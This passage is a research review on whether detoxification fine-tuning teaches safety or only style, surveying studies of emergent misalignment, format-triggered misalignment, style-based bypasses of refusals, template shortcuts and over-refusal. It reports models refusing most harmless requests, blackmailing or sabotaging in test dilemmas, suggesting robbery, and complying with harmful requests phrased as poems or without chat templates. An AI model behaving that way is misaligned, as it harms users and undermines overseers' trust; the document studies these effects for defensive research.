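A test for polite bias uses sentences with no rude words to remove, such as "Asians are good at math". The judge should assess whether the rewrite still makes the claim about the group, and ignore tone. A model that learned only to soften language will return the sentence more or less unchanged.

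A model can still pass by answering every statement about a group with a stock rebuttal. Testers can detect this by including harmless statements that resemble stereotypes. For example, "Women live longer than men on average" has the same form as a stereotype, but it is a fact that a doctor or an insurer might need. If the model turns it into a remark about people of all genders enjoying long lives, it is reacting to the form of the sentence, and its over-corrected version would still get an excellent toxicity score.

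There is good evidence that fine-tuning can carry a harmless pattern into contexts where it does damage, although this evidence doesn't come from rewrite pairs. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 questions and answers about situations where choosing by sex is normal, such as breeding farm animals. They then asked the models about fairness between men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. Broad alignment tests showed no considerable increase in misalignment, so a standard check would have missed the problem.

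In a similar experiment on privacy, Bakman and colleagues also checked how much of this effect came from shared vocabulary. They paraphrased the test questions to look as different as possible from the training questions, and separately removed the 20 most influential words. Both changes reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. For rewrite pairs, this suggests that new wording alone is too weak a test, because an item can use entirely different words and still have the structure the model learned to respond to.

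The test should use ordinary questions, with no text to rewrite, and measure harm and style leakage separately. One measure of harm is how often the model describes a successful CEO as a man. A measure of style leakage is how often an answer about changing a tyre contains a phrase typical of the safe rewrites, such as "diverse perspectives". If the model uses such phrases in tyre advice but still describes nearly every CEO as a man, it has learned only the style.

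Researchers can test for stock phrases once they have counted the most common openings in the training data. They can set the probability of a phrase's distinctive word to zero, which forces the model to write something else, and see whether its outputs are still safe. They can also attach the phrase to text that nobody has detoxified, as in "There is a perception that millennials are too sensitive and don't understand real work." If the toxicity score falls nearly as far as it does for a genuine rewrite, the phrase itself is lowering the score.

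### The evidence from SR_LLM

Raza and colleagues compared four versions of their model, and raters on their team scored the outputs from 1 to 5 for safety and for language understanding.

| Version | Epochs | Safety | Language | Fault in the printed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (the main version) | 1 | 5 | 4.99 | None noted |
| LoRA | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | Spanish phrases in an English sentence |
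| All weights trained | 5 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Stops mid-sentence |
| Prefix-tuned | 5 | 4.5 | 4.8 | Begins with an apology |

The paper concludes that one epoch is best. It prints one of a set of 100 examples, the claim about young male tech entrepreneurs, and the raters' comments beside the scores are all about that example. The prefix-tuned version also trained for five epochs and did nearly as well as the main version, so the number of epochs can't fully explain the results.

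The stray Spanish is more likely a sign that the longer training disturbed the model generally than a sign of overfitting. The training texts are all in English, so a model that had memorised them should produce more English. The Spanish would have come from the model's multilingual pretraining.

The main version's rewrite, which mentions "all genders and ages", is very close to the usual style of the training data. The five-epoch LoRA version addressed the original claim more directly by acknowledging the stereotype before disputing it. The raters may have marked it down for the Spanish alone, but they may also have preferred the familiar style. In any case, all four versions rewrote the same sentence under the same instruction, and a test of style would need to vary both.

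Stopping training early prevents some unwanted side effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models during training on insecure code and found that they mastered the task before they became misaligned on unrelated questions. In one case, stopping at step 8 instead of step 40 kept the skill and avoided the misalignment. But early stopping probably wouldn't prevent stock phrases, since a model is likely to learn them early.

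#### The style classifier

Raza and colleagues also ran a style classifier from ParlAI, a toolkit for dialogue research, on texts before and after rewriting. Traits such as "Hostile" and "Cruel" gave way to "Caring" and "Compassionate". They tested the change on 16,602 texts with a one-sample *t*-test, which divides the distance between an average and a fixed value by the uncertainty of the average:

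*t* = (average score − neutral value) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of texts. The result was *t* = 28.17, with a probability below 0.00001 of arising by chance. They take this as confirmation that the safety measures work.

The *t* value of 28.17 is large mostly because the sample is large. Dividing it by the square root of the sample size, 16,602, gives 0.22, so the average text was about a fifth of a standard deviation from neutral, which is conventionally a small effect. The test also compares the rewrites with a fixed neutral value, when the natural comparison is between each rewrite and its original. The paper says the 16,602 texts came from the training set, but its table lists only 13,999 texts in that set.

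Even a flawless version of this test would say little about safety. What matters is how likely the result is under each explanation:

*p*(gentler style | learned safety) / *p*(gentler style | learned only a style)

A model that learned to remove hostility will almost certainly sound gentler, but so will one that only imitates the annotators, because their instructions asked for a positive manner. The probability of a gentler tone is close to 1 under both explanations, so the ratio is about 1 and the finding barely changes the odds between them.

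#### The result that counts against style

One set of SR_LLM scores, however, is evidence against overfitting to style. Compared with prompting, tuning lowered Llama 3.2's toxic share by 0.1 points on the researchers' own test set and by 4.1 points on ToxiGen, which comes from another source and mostly sounds calm. Subtracting the second reduction from the first gives a gap of −4.0 points, whereas overfitting to style should make the gap positive.

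This deserves some weight, but not much. The prompted model was already at 5.6% on the familiar texts, which left little room for improvement. The ToxiGen test also kept the rewriting task and used statements about social groups, much like the stereotypes in the training pairs, so only part of the style changed. Running the model on a few hundred of ToxiGen's benign statements would have shown whether it also gave stock rebuttals to those.

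### Changing the form of the test

SR_LLM and the models from Zhang and colleagues were trained on rewrite pairs. The next few studies used models trained on other material, such as ratings, stereotypes and ordinary instructions, so applying their results to rewrite pairs is an inference.

#### Rating speakers separately and side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version with the same intent. Three language models rated both versions from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. For each trait, the researchers measured bias with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

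All three models favoured standard English when rating tweets one at a time, and generally favoured it more when rating both versions side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, *d* exceeded 0.5 on two thirds of the traits in separate ratings and on all but one trait in side-by-side ratings.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score that the original model had given the standard English version. When the fine-tuned model rated the versions separately, as it had in training, its bias decreased for half the traits. When it rated them side by side, its bias decreased for four traits and increased for the other eight, including intelligence and politeness.

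The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved in separate ratings. Its introduction lists mostly positive traits, such as articulation, but its results section reports that the bias for articulation grew. The overall pattern is probably more reliable than the result for any single trait. The model had learned to give equal scores to tweets rated one at a time, but this didn't reliably carry over to direct comparisons. Both tests used the same dialects and kind of tweet, and differed only in the form of the question.

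An equivalent test for rewriting would show the model two job applicants' statements, one in each dialect, and ask it to choose between them. A detoxifier that treats each statement fairly on its own might still favor the one in standard English.

#### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared debiasing methods on two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. All the training data came from StereoSet. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of similar sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it, and tests which one a model assigns a higher probability. On both benchmarks, a score of 50 means no preference.

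One simpler method fine-tunes a model on StereoSet sentences that contradict stereotypes. The researchers' own method, BiasUnlearn, also lowers the probability of the stereotyped sentences and keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's. If the score for a type of bias drops below 50, the software swaps the two sets of sentences to keep the model from learning the opposite prejudice. The table shows how far Mistral 7B's scores are from 50, so lower is better.

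| | StereoSet: before | Simple fine-tuning | BiasUnlearn | CrowS-Pairs: before | Simple fine-tuning | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 19.83 | 1.98 | 1.40 | 12.98 | 8.78 | 1.15 |
| Race | 16.31 | 2.78 | 0.67 | 4.72 | 4.09 | 2.83 |
| Religion | 7.24 | 4.59 | 1.49 | 19.52 | 21.43 | 1.43 |

Simple fine-tuning removed almost all of the measured gender bias on StereoSet but only a third on CrowS-Pairs. For religion, the CrowS-Pairs score got slightly worse, but the percentages fit a set of 105 sentence pairs. If that is the set's size, the score changed by only two pairs, and it is fairer to say that no improvement transferred than that the bias got worse.

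The result depends on the model. With Llama 3 8B, the same simple method lowered the religion score on CrowS-Pairs from 74.29 to 51.43, a bigger improvement than on StereoSet. A third method, CAFIE, adjusts a model's probabilities as it generates text, without training. It left GPT-2 Medium slightly more biased about religion on StereoSet but lowered its CrowS-Pairs score from 72.38 to 50.48. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which benchmark they used.

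Liu and colleagues suggest that an unexpected rise in language modelling score can be a warning sign. Simple fine-tuning raised this score on StereoSet by 1.69 points for Mistral and 4.32 for Llama. There is no obvious reason for debiasing to improve a model's language, so they interpreted the increase as overfitting to StereoSet's sentences.

When Llama 3 8B was trained with DPO, its stereotype score kept falling as training went on, and without careful control it would fall below 50 and reverse the bias. A model would behave this way if it had learned the shortcut of choosing whichever sentence contradicts the stereotype, much like relying on a stock rebuttal in a rewrite.

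The two benchmarks differ in content as well as form. For instance, StereoSet divides race by nationality, while CrowS-Pairs divides it by skin colour. A poor result on the second benchmark could therefore mean that the model overfitted to style or that its training didn't cover the groups in that benchmark. The four-cell test avoids this ambiguity by putting the same claim in both styles.

#### Prompts that bring bad behaviour back

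A model can also look safe in every format tested and still misbehave in an untested one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code in its training data, the rate rose to 25%. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples had the same weakness.

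Much of a language model's toxic writing presumably comes from forum threads and comment sections in its pretraining data. If detoxification works like the good chat answers here, a polite question would be a poor test for any remaining toxicity. The unfamiliar styles in a four-cell test should include a comment thread for the model to continue, with usernames and replies, even if the product will only answer questions.

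### When Style Breaks Safety

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) ran the published experiment most similar to the four-cell test. They collected 2,134 unsafe requests from seven benchmarks and separated each into its harmful subject and the words that only ask for a format, such as a list. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when the format words were present, although those words don't make the request more harmful.

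To find out whether training could cause this, they fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions each. They trained one copy on requests for lists, another on requests for poems and a third on a mix of styles. They trained two more on the list and poem requests with the style words at the end. They then wrote every unsafe request in each of six styles and tested every copy on every style, repeating the experiment three times.

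Compliance with unsafe requests rose everywhere, as it often does after fine-tuning, but it rose most when the test style matched the training style. A model trained on harmless poems became especially likely to write harmful ones. Whether the style words came at the beginning or the end of the request made little difference. Mixing in plainly worded instructions reduced the effect. Training on lists also made the model less safe in other styles. Training on the mix of styles reduced safety the least.

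The SafeStyle defence adds 50 examples of safe responses to unsafe requests, written in the same style as the rest of the training data. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to Llama 3.1 8B's rate of compliance with unsafe requests. For each style, the model was fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions in that style and tested on unsafe requests in the same style.

| Training style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
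|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |

Ordinary safety examples, in their original mix of styles, were enough to prevent the increase for lists. For poems, they prevented only a little over half of it, while safety examples written as poem requests prevented all of it. The model's learning about refusal evidently carried over in part to new styles, and how much carried over varied a good deal by style.

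Xiao and colleagues trained models on harmless material, which made them less safe when requests matched the style of that material. Detoxification rewrite pairs should instead make a model safer in the matching style, but may do nothing in other styles. It is reasonable to expect the style of a request to affect whether models trained on rewrite pairs behave safely, as it did here, but these experiments didn't include any such models.

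### Evidence that style can change behaviour

Learning a style and learning safety may be harder to separate than this report has so far assumed, because people who write in a certain way also tend to behave in a certain way, and language models are trained on a great deal of their writing. If so, training a model on gentle rewrites might make it gentler in substance as well as in style.

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in the blog post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about Wikipedia topics, and another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models checked the rewrites for hostility, invented claims and derogatory remarks, and about 2,000 passed. These pairs are the reverse of detoxification pairs, since the polite version is the original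 and the crude one is the training target.

The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the crude versions and another on the polite ones, then asked both a set of open-ended questions unrelated to the training topics. Of the crude copy's 75 answers with the worst automatic ratings, the author judged ten clearly malicious and two merely selfish. The polite copy gave no malicious answers. In one of its worst replies, the crude copy took on the voice of a man demanding help to track down a woman who had left him, although none of the training texts should have contained anything like that.

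Most of the badly rated answers were harmless, though. The automatic judge gave low marks for swearing itself, even after the author told it to ignore tone. An early version gave 10 out of 100 to a cheerful and mostly accurate description of a seed vault in Svalbard. Rewrites have the opposite problem, because a judge gives high marks for politeness. Taken at face value, the scores would have shown far more misalignment than the experiment actually found.

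The author summarized the answers as all sounding like the sort of person who swears a lot. That fits the idea that the model learned a character along with a vocabulary. But the experiment used one small model, and one person did nearly all the judging, with relatives checking ten of the ratings. The training also made the model less coherent, which could explain some of the stranger replies.

#### Narrow training with broad effects

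The profanity experiment followed better-known work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behave badly on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model that, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

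*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the change to a pattern of internal activity that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training the insecure-code model on only 120 examples of secure code brought it back to 0% misaligned answers, and a small number of correct answers from a different domain also worked.

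This is encouraging for rewrite pairs because it shows that a modest amount of good data can affect behavior far outside its subject. However, the misaligned models had originally behaved well, and the examples may only have restored that behavior. A detoxification dataset has to make a model better than it was at the start, which could be harder.

Other evidence casts some doubt on whether tone alone would trigger such a broad change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that four unrelated domains share an internal structure related to character in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 82% of that structure lay outside the corresponding structure for style. If that holds for other models, style and character overlap somewhat but are mostly separate, and a rewrite that changes only the tone would affect a small part of the character structure.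 In *megasilverfist's shortform*, megasilverfist, who ran the profanity experiment, reports that different kinds of training produce at least two distinct directions of misalignment inside a model. The effects of training on swearing and on insecure code may therefore spread through different mechanisms.

#### Good examples that do and don't generalise

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from Anthropic's efforts to train Claude not to take unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional workplace dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. However, training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Similarly, a model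 tuned on rewrite pairs might do well only on more rewrite pairs.

A much smaller dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These examples are quite different from the test, where Claude itself has to act. Training on this dataset matched the best result on the test dilemmas with about 1/28 of the data and also improved the audit scores.

In the last step of making that dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Kutasov and colleagues found that the rate of bad behaviour was 19% without this step and about 1% with it. This is strong evidence that rewritten text can teach more than tone. But these rewrites changed the reasoning in full answers to real questions, and the model trained on them as answers. A detoxification rewrite that replaces an insult with a euphemism in someone else's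 tweet gives a model far less to learn from.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. The researchers gave models extra training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The choice of documents affected the models' behaviour in tests that resembled the documents. In ordinary chat, both kinds led to similar behaviour, and in tasks where the model acts on its own, neither made a detectable difference.

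Among the studies that used rewrite pairs, the one by Beniwal and colleagues gives the clearest hint that style can spread. Their aya-expanse-8B model's own writing may have become more toxic because it picked up the irritable tone of the safe comments it trained on.

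## Reducing overfitting to style

Most methods for reducing overfitting to style come from research on refusals or on a model's general behavior, and few researchers have tried them on rewrite pairs. The easiest methods change only the training data, so a team would normally try those first.

### Varying the data

To keep any one phrasing from recurring across the pairs, a team can give each toxic text several safe rewrites in different tones. "Millennials are too sensitive and don't understand real work" could have these three:

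- "I swear some millennials are way too touchy and have no idea what real work is."
- "There are millennials who take offence easily and don't understand hard work."
- "Certain members of the millennial generation appear overly sensitive and unfamiliar with demanding work."

All three rewrites limit the claim to some millennials and keep the complaint, but they differ in tone, opening and vocabulary. During training, the adjustments for limiting the claim should add up, while those for tone should partly cancel out. Always predicting the same stock opening also no longer gives the lowest loss. If three openings are equally common and the model can't predict which one comes next, its best option is to give each a probability of 1/3. Its loss on the opening then stays at about log 3, or 1.10, instead of falling towards zero.

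ParaDetox has up to three paraphrases of each sentence, but they are mostly light edits in the same register. None of the rewrite studies compares training on one tone with training on several. The nearest evidence is Xiao and colleagues' finding that training on a mix of styles reduced safety less than training on a single style. At ParaDetox's prices, 3,000 rewrites would cost only a few hundred dollars. Using a language model would be far cheaper, but if one model writes all three versions of a sentence, they may share unintended stylistic patterns.

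To limit over-correction, the data should also include harmless texts whose "safe version" is an exact copy. Too many of these pairs could teach the model to copy toxic text as well, the problem COUNT was designed to fix.

Adding ordinary requests and answers to the fine-tuning data shows the model that the tone of the rewrites is only for rewriting. Bai and colleagues added such data to preserve helpfulness. The model can write these answers itself before fine-tuning. This is inexpensive and, judging by Fraser and colleagues' results, disrupts its existing safety training less than using answers from elsewhere.

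A set of 10,000 items might look like this:

| Part | Items | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 toxic or biased posts, each with three safe rewrites in different tones | 3,000 | Learning a single tone or stock opening |
| Harmful claims in reports, speeches and dialogue, each with a safe rewrite | 1,500 | Looking for harm only in irritable posts |
| Harmless texts, left unchanged | 2,500 | Over-correction |
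| Ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers | 2,500 | Using the tone of the rewrites everywhere |
| Questions about people and groups, with fair direct answers | 500 | Being safe only when asked to rewrite |

Many of the harmless texts should resemble harmful ones. They could include angry film reviews, tweets in African American English, and facts phrased like stereotypes, such as "Women live longer than men on average." Easy cases such as "I enjoy painting" teach the model much less about when not to rewrite.

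These proportions are only a starting point, since nobody has tested this mix. The mix needs more unchanged texts if the trained model still alters harmless posts, and fewer if the model starts returning insults untouched.

### Stopping early on an unfamiliar style

Since early stopping on held-out pairs rewards the house style, a team can instead monitor two cells of the four-cell test: harmful claims in an unfamiliar style, and harmless texts in the training style. With invented numbers, a run might go like this:

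| Epochs | Toxic outputs, held-out pairs | Toxic outputs, unfamiliar style | Harmless texts altered, training style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 7% | 25% | 18% |
| 3 | 6% | 29% | 30% |

Ordinary early stopping would continue training to the third epoch because the score on held-out pairs is still improving. Judging by the other two columns, it would be better to stop after the first. With 300 texts in the unfamiliar style, each percentage has a sampling error of about 5 points, so the rise from 24% to 25% is too small to be meaningful by itself, but the doubling of altered harmless texts is clear.

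The team needs another unfamiliar style for the final test, because choosing the version that does best on a set of texts makes its score on that set too optimistic. Apart from that, the team needs only a few hundred extra texts and the time to score them at each check.

No published study seems to have tested early stopping on rewrite pairs, and it may not work if a model learns the shortcut before anything else. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they used reinforcement learning to train models to refuse harmful requests. In the first 40 steps, the models came to depend on the prompt's format. That dependence then weakened, but until about step 100 the models refused more and more harmless requests that contained alarming words. Stopping at step 40 would have left the dependence on format near its worst, and stopping at step 100 would have left more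 needless refusals. The training itself has to change if every stopping point leaves a problem like these.

### Blocking shortcuts during training

Liu and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Chat software wraps each user's message in a template that marks who is speaking and sometimes adds a general instruction. Safety training data nearly always contains the template, so a model can learn to base its refusals on the template rather than on whether the request is harmful.

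To test this, the researchers removed the template without changing the request. After ordinary supervised safety training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model resisted 99% of the harmful requests in one benchmark with the template and 78% without it. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the figures were 99% and 72%. One safety-trained model refused to write fake reviews for a phone repair shop when the template was present, but planned them in detail without it.

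Safety training did not cause most of the dependence on the template in Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. Before safety training, removing the template already lowered its results by 13.8 percentage points, and supervised safety training raised that drop only to 15.8. The DeepSeek model barely depended on the template before safety training, with an average drop of 1.2 points over three benchmarks. Users of a hosted chatbot can't usually remove the template, so the drop matters most for models that people run themselves.

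The other shortcut was to refuse requests that contained sensitive words, largely regardless of whether they were harmful. The researchers took 150 harmful requests and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, using the same sensitive words. A model trained with GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, resisted 98.7% of the harmful requests but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones.

#### How the method works

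The method first finds the words that trigger refusals. It masks each word *w* in a harmful request and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes:

sensitivity(*w*) = | average of [log *p*(*y*ₜ | request with *w* masked) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | request)] |

The average is over the tokens *y*ₜ of the refusal. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request containing up to 15 of the most sensitive words, and another model writes a helpful answer. For supervised training, this added 627 harmless examples to 1,000 harmful ones. Harmless examples were therefore 39% of the total, close to the share of unchanged texts among the rewriting tasks in the mix above (36%).

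To deal with the template, the researchers added a term to the loss for harmful requests:

*L* = −log *p*(refusal | request, template) − α log *p*(refusal | request, template hidden)

Hiding the template means preventing the model from attending to those tokens. With α at 0.5, the model has to learn to refuse without them. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the first three columns averaged over several benchmarks:

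| Training | Harmful requests resisted (%) | Drop without template (points) | Harmless requests refused (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 46.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 67.7 |
| Supervised | 90.2 | 12.8 | 48.7 | 62.1 |
| Supervised, with both additions | 86.1 | 3.6 | 33.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 99.9 | 6.5 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| GRPO, with both additions | 97.1 | 3.6 | 31.0 | 65.8 |

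The additions substantially reduced the template gap and needless refusals, but they also lowered resistance to harmful requests by three or four points. The supervised result was replicated across three random seeds on a smaller model, where the gap fell from 23.8 to 11.9 points. But the trained models still refused almost a third of the harmless requests, while the original model had refused hardly any.

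Much of the reduction in needless refusals doesn't depend on the sensitivity score. When the researchers chose the words at random, supervised training with the harmless examples still reduced needless refusals from 48.7% to 35.3%, compared with 28.0% when they chose the most sensitive words. However, resistance to harmful requests fell further with random words, to 80.2% instead of 85.9%.

Removing one shortcut can also lead a model to rely on another. With GRPO, adding only the harmless examples reduced needless refusals to 28.7% but raised the template gap from 6.5 to 12.9 points. Similarly, if a team removed every stock opening from its rewrites, the model might come to rely on the rewrites' cheerful tone. The team should therefore repeat all its style tests after each fix.

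#### Applying it to rewrite pairs

Liu and colleagues trained on refusals, and they list response styles among the shortcuts they did not study. Their search for sensitive words should transfer easily to detoxification rewrites. A team could mask each word of a toxic post and measure the change in the probability of the safe rewrite. If masking "millennials" changes the probability as much as masking the words that make the claim unfair, the training data needs more harmless sentences about millennials, each with the unchanged sentence as its target.

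Hiding the prompt would work less well for rewriting, because a rewriter needs an instruction that specifies the task. A reasonable substitute is to train on each pair with several differently worded instructions.

The added computation is noticeable but not prohibitive. Scoring a request takes one calculation per word plus one for the original, repeated for each version of the template, and the extra loss term takes a second calculation for each harmful example. Using the harmless examples alone takes much less computation and is worth trying first.

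### Giving reasons along with the rewrite

A rewrite pair shows what to write but not why. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues described earlier, examples of good behaviour worked far better when they also explained the ethical reasons for it.

To get the explanations, the researchers told the model to think carefully about transparency, rules and its own uncertainty while it wrote the examples, then deleted that instruction before training. In one of the original answers, the model analysed its situation and declined to sabotage a rival system. In an answer written with the instruction, it also recognised that the sabotage meant falsifying records and looked for a legitimate way to object.

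Including reasons in the training examples did not help enough when the examples were too similar to the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on examples of advice about ethical dilemmas generalized better.

Training on text other than conversations also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the character was thinking. The researchers suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI characters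 behave, and that the stories change this. They don't know which features of the stories matter.

All this suggests that rewrite pairs leave out the most useful part, the reason for the change. For the millennials sentence, it might be "This treats a complaint about some people as a fact about everyone born in a fifteen-year period. The complaint can stay if the writer specifies who it is about." To predict that text, the model has to identify what is wrong with the claim, which it never has to do to predict a stock opening. A team could put the reason before the rewrite, or turn the pair into a conversation in which somebody asks whether their post is unfair and the model explains and suggests a new wording. The conversation would also train the model to answer a question, bringing the data closer to ordinary use.

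#### DetoxLLM's explanations

*DetoxLLM* offers the most direct test of explanations in rewrite data. ChatGPT explained in at most three sentences why each text was toxic, naming the type of toxicity, such as a personal attack or hate towards a group. The researchers trained some models to write the explanation before the rewrite, and others to write only the rewrite.

All the training texts came from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter. The researchers tested the models on ParaDetox, which draws on the same kinds of platform, and on texts from other sources, including Fox News and YouTube comments. The table gives joint scores out of 100.

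| Model | New sources, rewrite only | New sources, with explanation | ParaDetox, rewrite only | ParaDetox, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.5 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 54.5 |
| BART | 43.2 | 32.7 | 61.0 | 56.9 |
| T5 | 40.9 | 28.9 | 61.1 | 61.0 |

Explanations helped Llama on new sources and made no real difference on familiar ones, as one would expect if they made the model less dependent on the style of its training data. They hurt the two smaller models, much more on new sources than on familiar ones, mainly because the rewrites drifted from the original meaning. This may be because small models write poor explanations and then follow them.

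Even Llama's gain from explanations is less impressive than it looks. The paper says that Llama trained with explanations had the best joint score, but in its own results a Llama trained on ParaDetox without explanations scored 60.3 on new sources. That model kept much more of the meaning but left more of the toxicity. Human raters gave one of the top two grades to 67.5% of the rewrites from Llama with explanations and 65.6% of those from a BART model trained without them.

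Explanations can also become formulaic. "This text contains offensive language and attacks a group" would fit thousands of examples, and asking ChatGPT to name the type of toxicity encourages such sentences. The reason given for the millennials example is more useful because it would be wrong for most other texts. Annotators would have to write or check reasons that specific, which costs more than a ChatGPT call. The model also has to generate more text for each rewrite.

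None of these experiments measured whether explanations changed the model's writing in open-ended generation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment came from Anthropic seven months after the encouraging results on reasons and stories. If a leading lab still has this trouble with carefully written character data, a team with a few thousand rewritten tweets should expect narrow effects until its tests show otherwise.

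### Training on direct answers

If the aim is to improve the model's own writing, a team can drop the toxic text and train on good answers to questions. OpenAI tried this with GPT-3 in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021). The researchers first wrote down the positions they wanted the model to take on sensitive subjects, then fine-tuned it on just 80 questions with answers by a professional writer. Seventy questions were on broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed weaknesses found in testing.

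A control model fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia had an average toxicity score between those of the original model and the model trained on the answers, so good prose alone explained only part of the improvement. Three raters who didn't know which model had written each answer also judged that the trained model's answers fitted the chosen positions better. The effect was greatest in the largest model, and most scores for general ability stayed within 1% of the original model's.

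The main test used questions and answers, like the training data, so it can't rule out overfitting to style. A better indication comes from a test in which the models completed phrases such as "She was very" and the researchers looked for the most typical word. The original models' words for women included a slur and a body part, while the trained models' included "independent". Some new biases also appeared. The largest trained model's top word for Muslims was "heterosexual", and the trained models' words for Jewish people included "intelligence", which is also a stereotype.

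Unlike training on rewrite pairs, this method trains the relevant probability, *p*(answer | question), and it needs very little data. But it depends more on the writer. The published answer about beauty is that standards differ, followed by a list of what various people value. A model could learn to answer every question that way, including those with a correct answer. A team that already has rewrite pairs could use them to find topics that need direct answers, although nobody has compared the two kinds of data on the same model.

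### Starting before fine-tuning

A more ambitious option is to change what a model learns before its safety training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents discussing its "model spec", a statement of how it should behave. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents described.

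Rewrite pairs are also ambiguous about which rule they teach. A pair that turns "All politicians are crooks" into "Some politicians are corrupt" fits both a rule to be accurate and a rule to sound moderate. Nothing in the pair favours accuracy, but first training the model on documents that explain the rule might help it learn to be accurate rather than just sound moderate.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefit of their documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's similar experiments, described earlier, were less successful. Whether this kind of training works seems to depend on details that researchers don't yet understand.

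It is also expensive for anyone who isn't developing a model from scratch. Anthropic's smaller set of stories was a manageable 14 million tokens, but the documents work on a base model that has not yet learned to chat, so a team would have to repeat the original developer's chat and safety training. Neither group tested its documents with rewrite pairs.

### Keeping the rewriter separate

A team that only wants to rewrite other people's text can avoid many of these problems by training a separate rewriter instead of fine-tuning its main model. The rewriter may still overfit to style, but that style can't affect the main model's answers about changing a tyre, and the main model keeps its abilities and existing safety training. With LoRA, both tasks can use one copy of the large model, because the team can store the added matrices separately and apply them only for rewriting.

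*DetoxLLM* adds a useful safeguard, a small classifier that compares each rewrite with the original and warns the user if the meaning seems to have changed. The researchers kept training texts that can't be made safe without changing their meaning, and relied on the classifier to flag the rewrites.

In tests, the classifier was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best existing one, but the test may have been too easy. The pairs with the same meaning came from human paraphrasers, who edit lightly, while the pairs with a changed meaning had rewrites by the researchers' model. A classifier that detects only heavy editing would do well on this test, but it would miss the most dangerous rewrites, which reverse a claim by adding or removing a single word.

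A separate rewriter can also clean up a chatbot's replies before users see them, but this requires running a second model on every reply. This works for rude or openly prejudiced text, but it can't correct a pattern spread over many replies that each look harmless. For example, if a chatbot describes nine out of ten successful CEOs as men, a good rewriter will leave every description unchanged because none is objectionable on its own.
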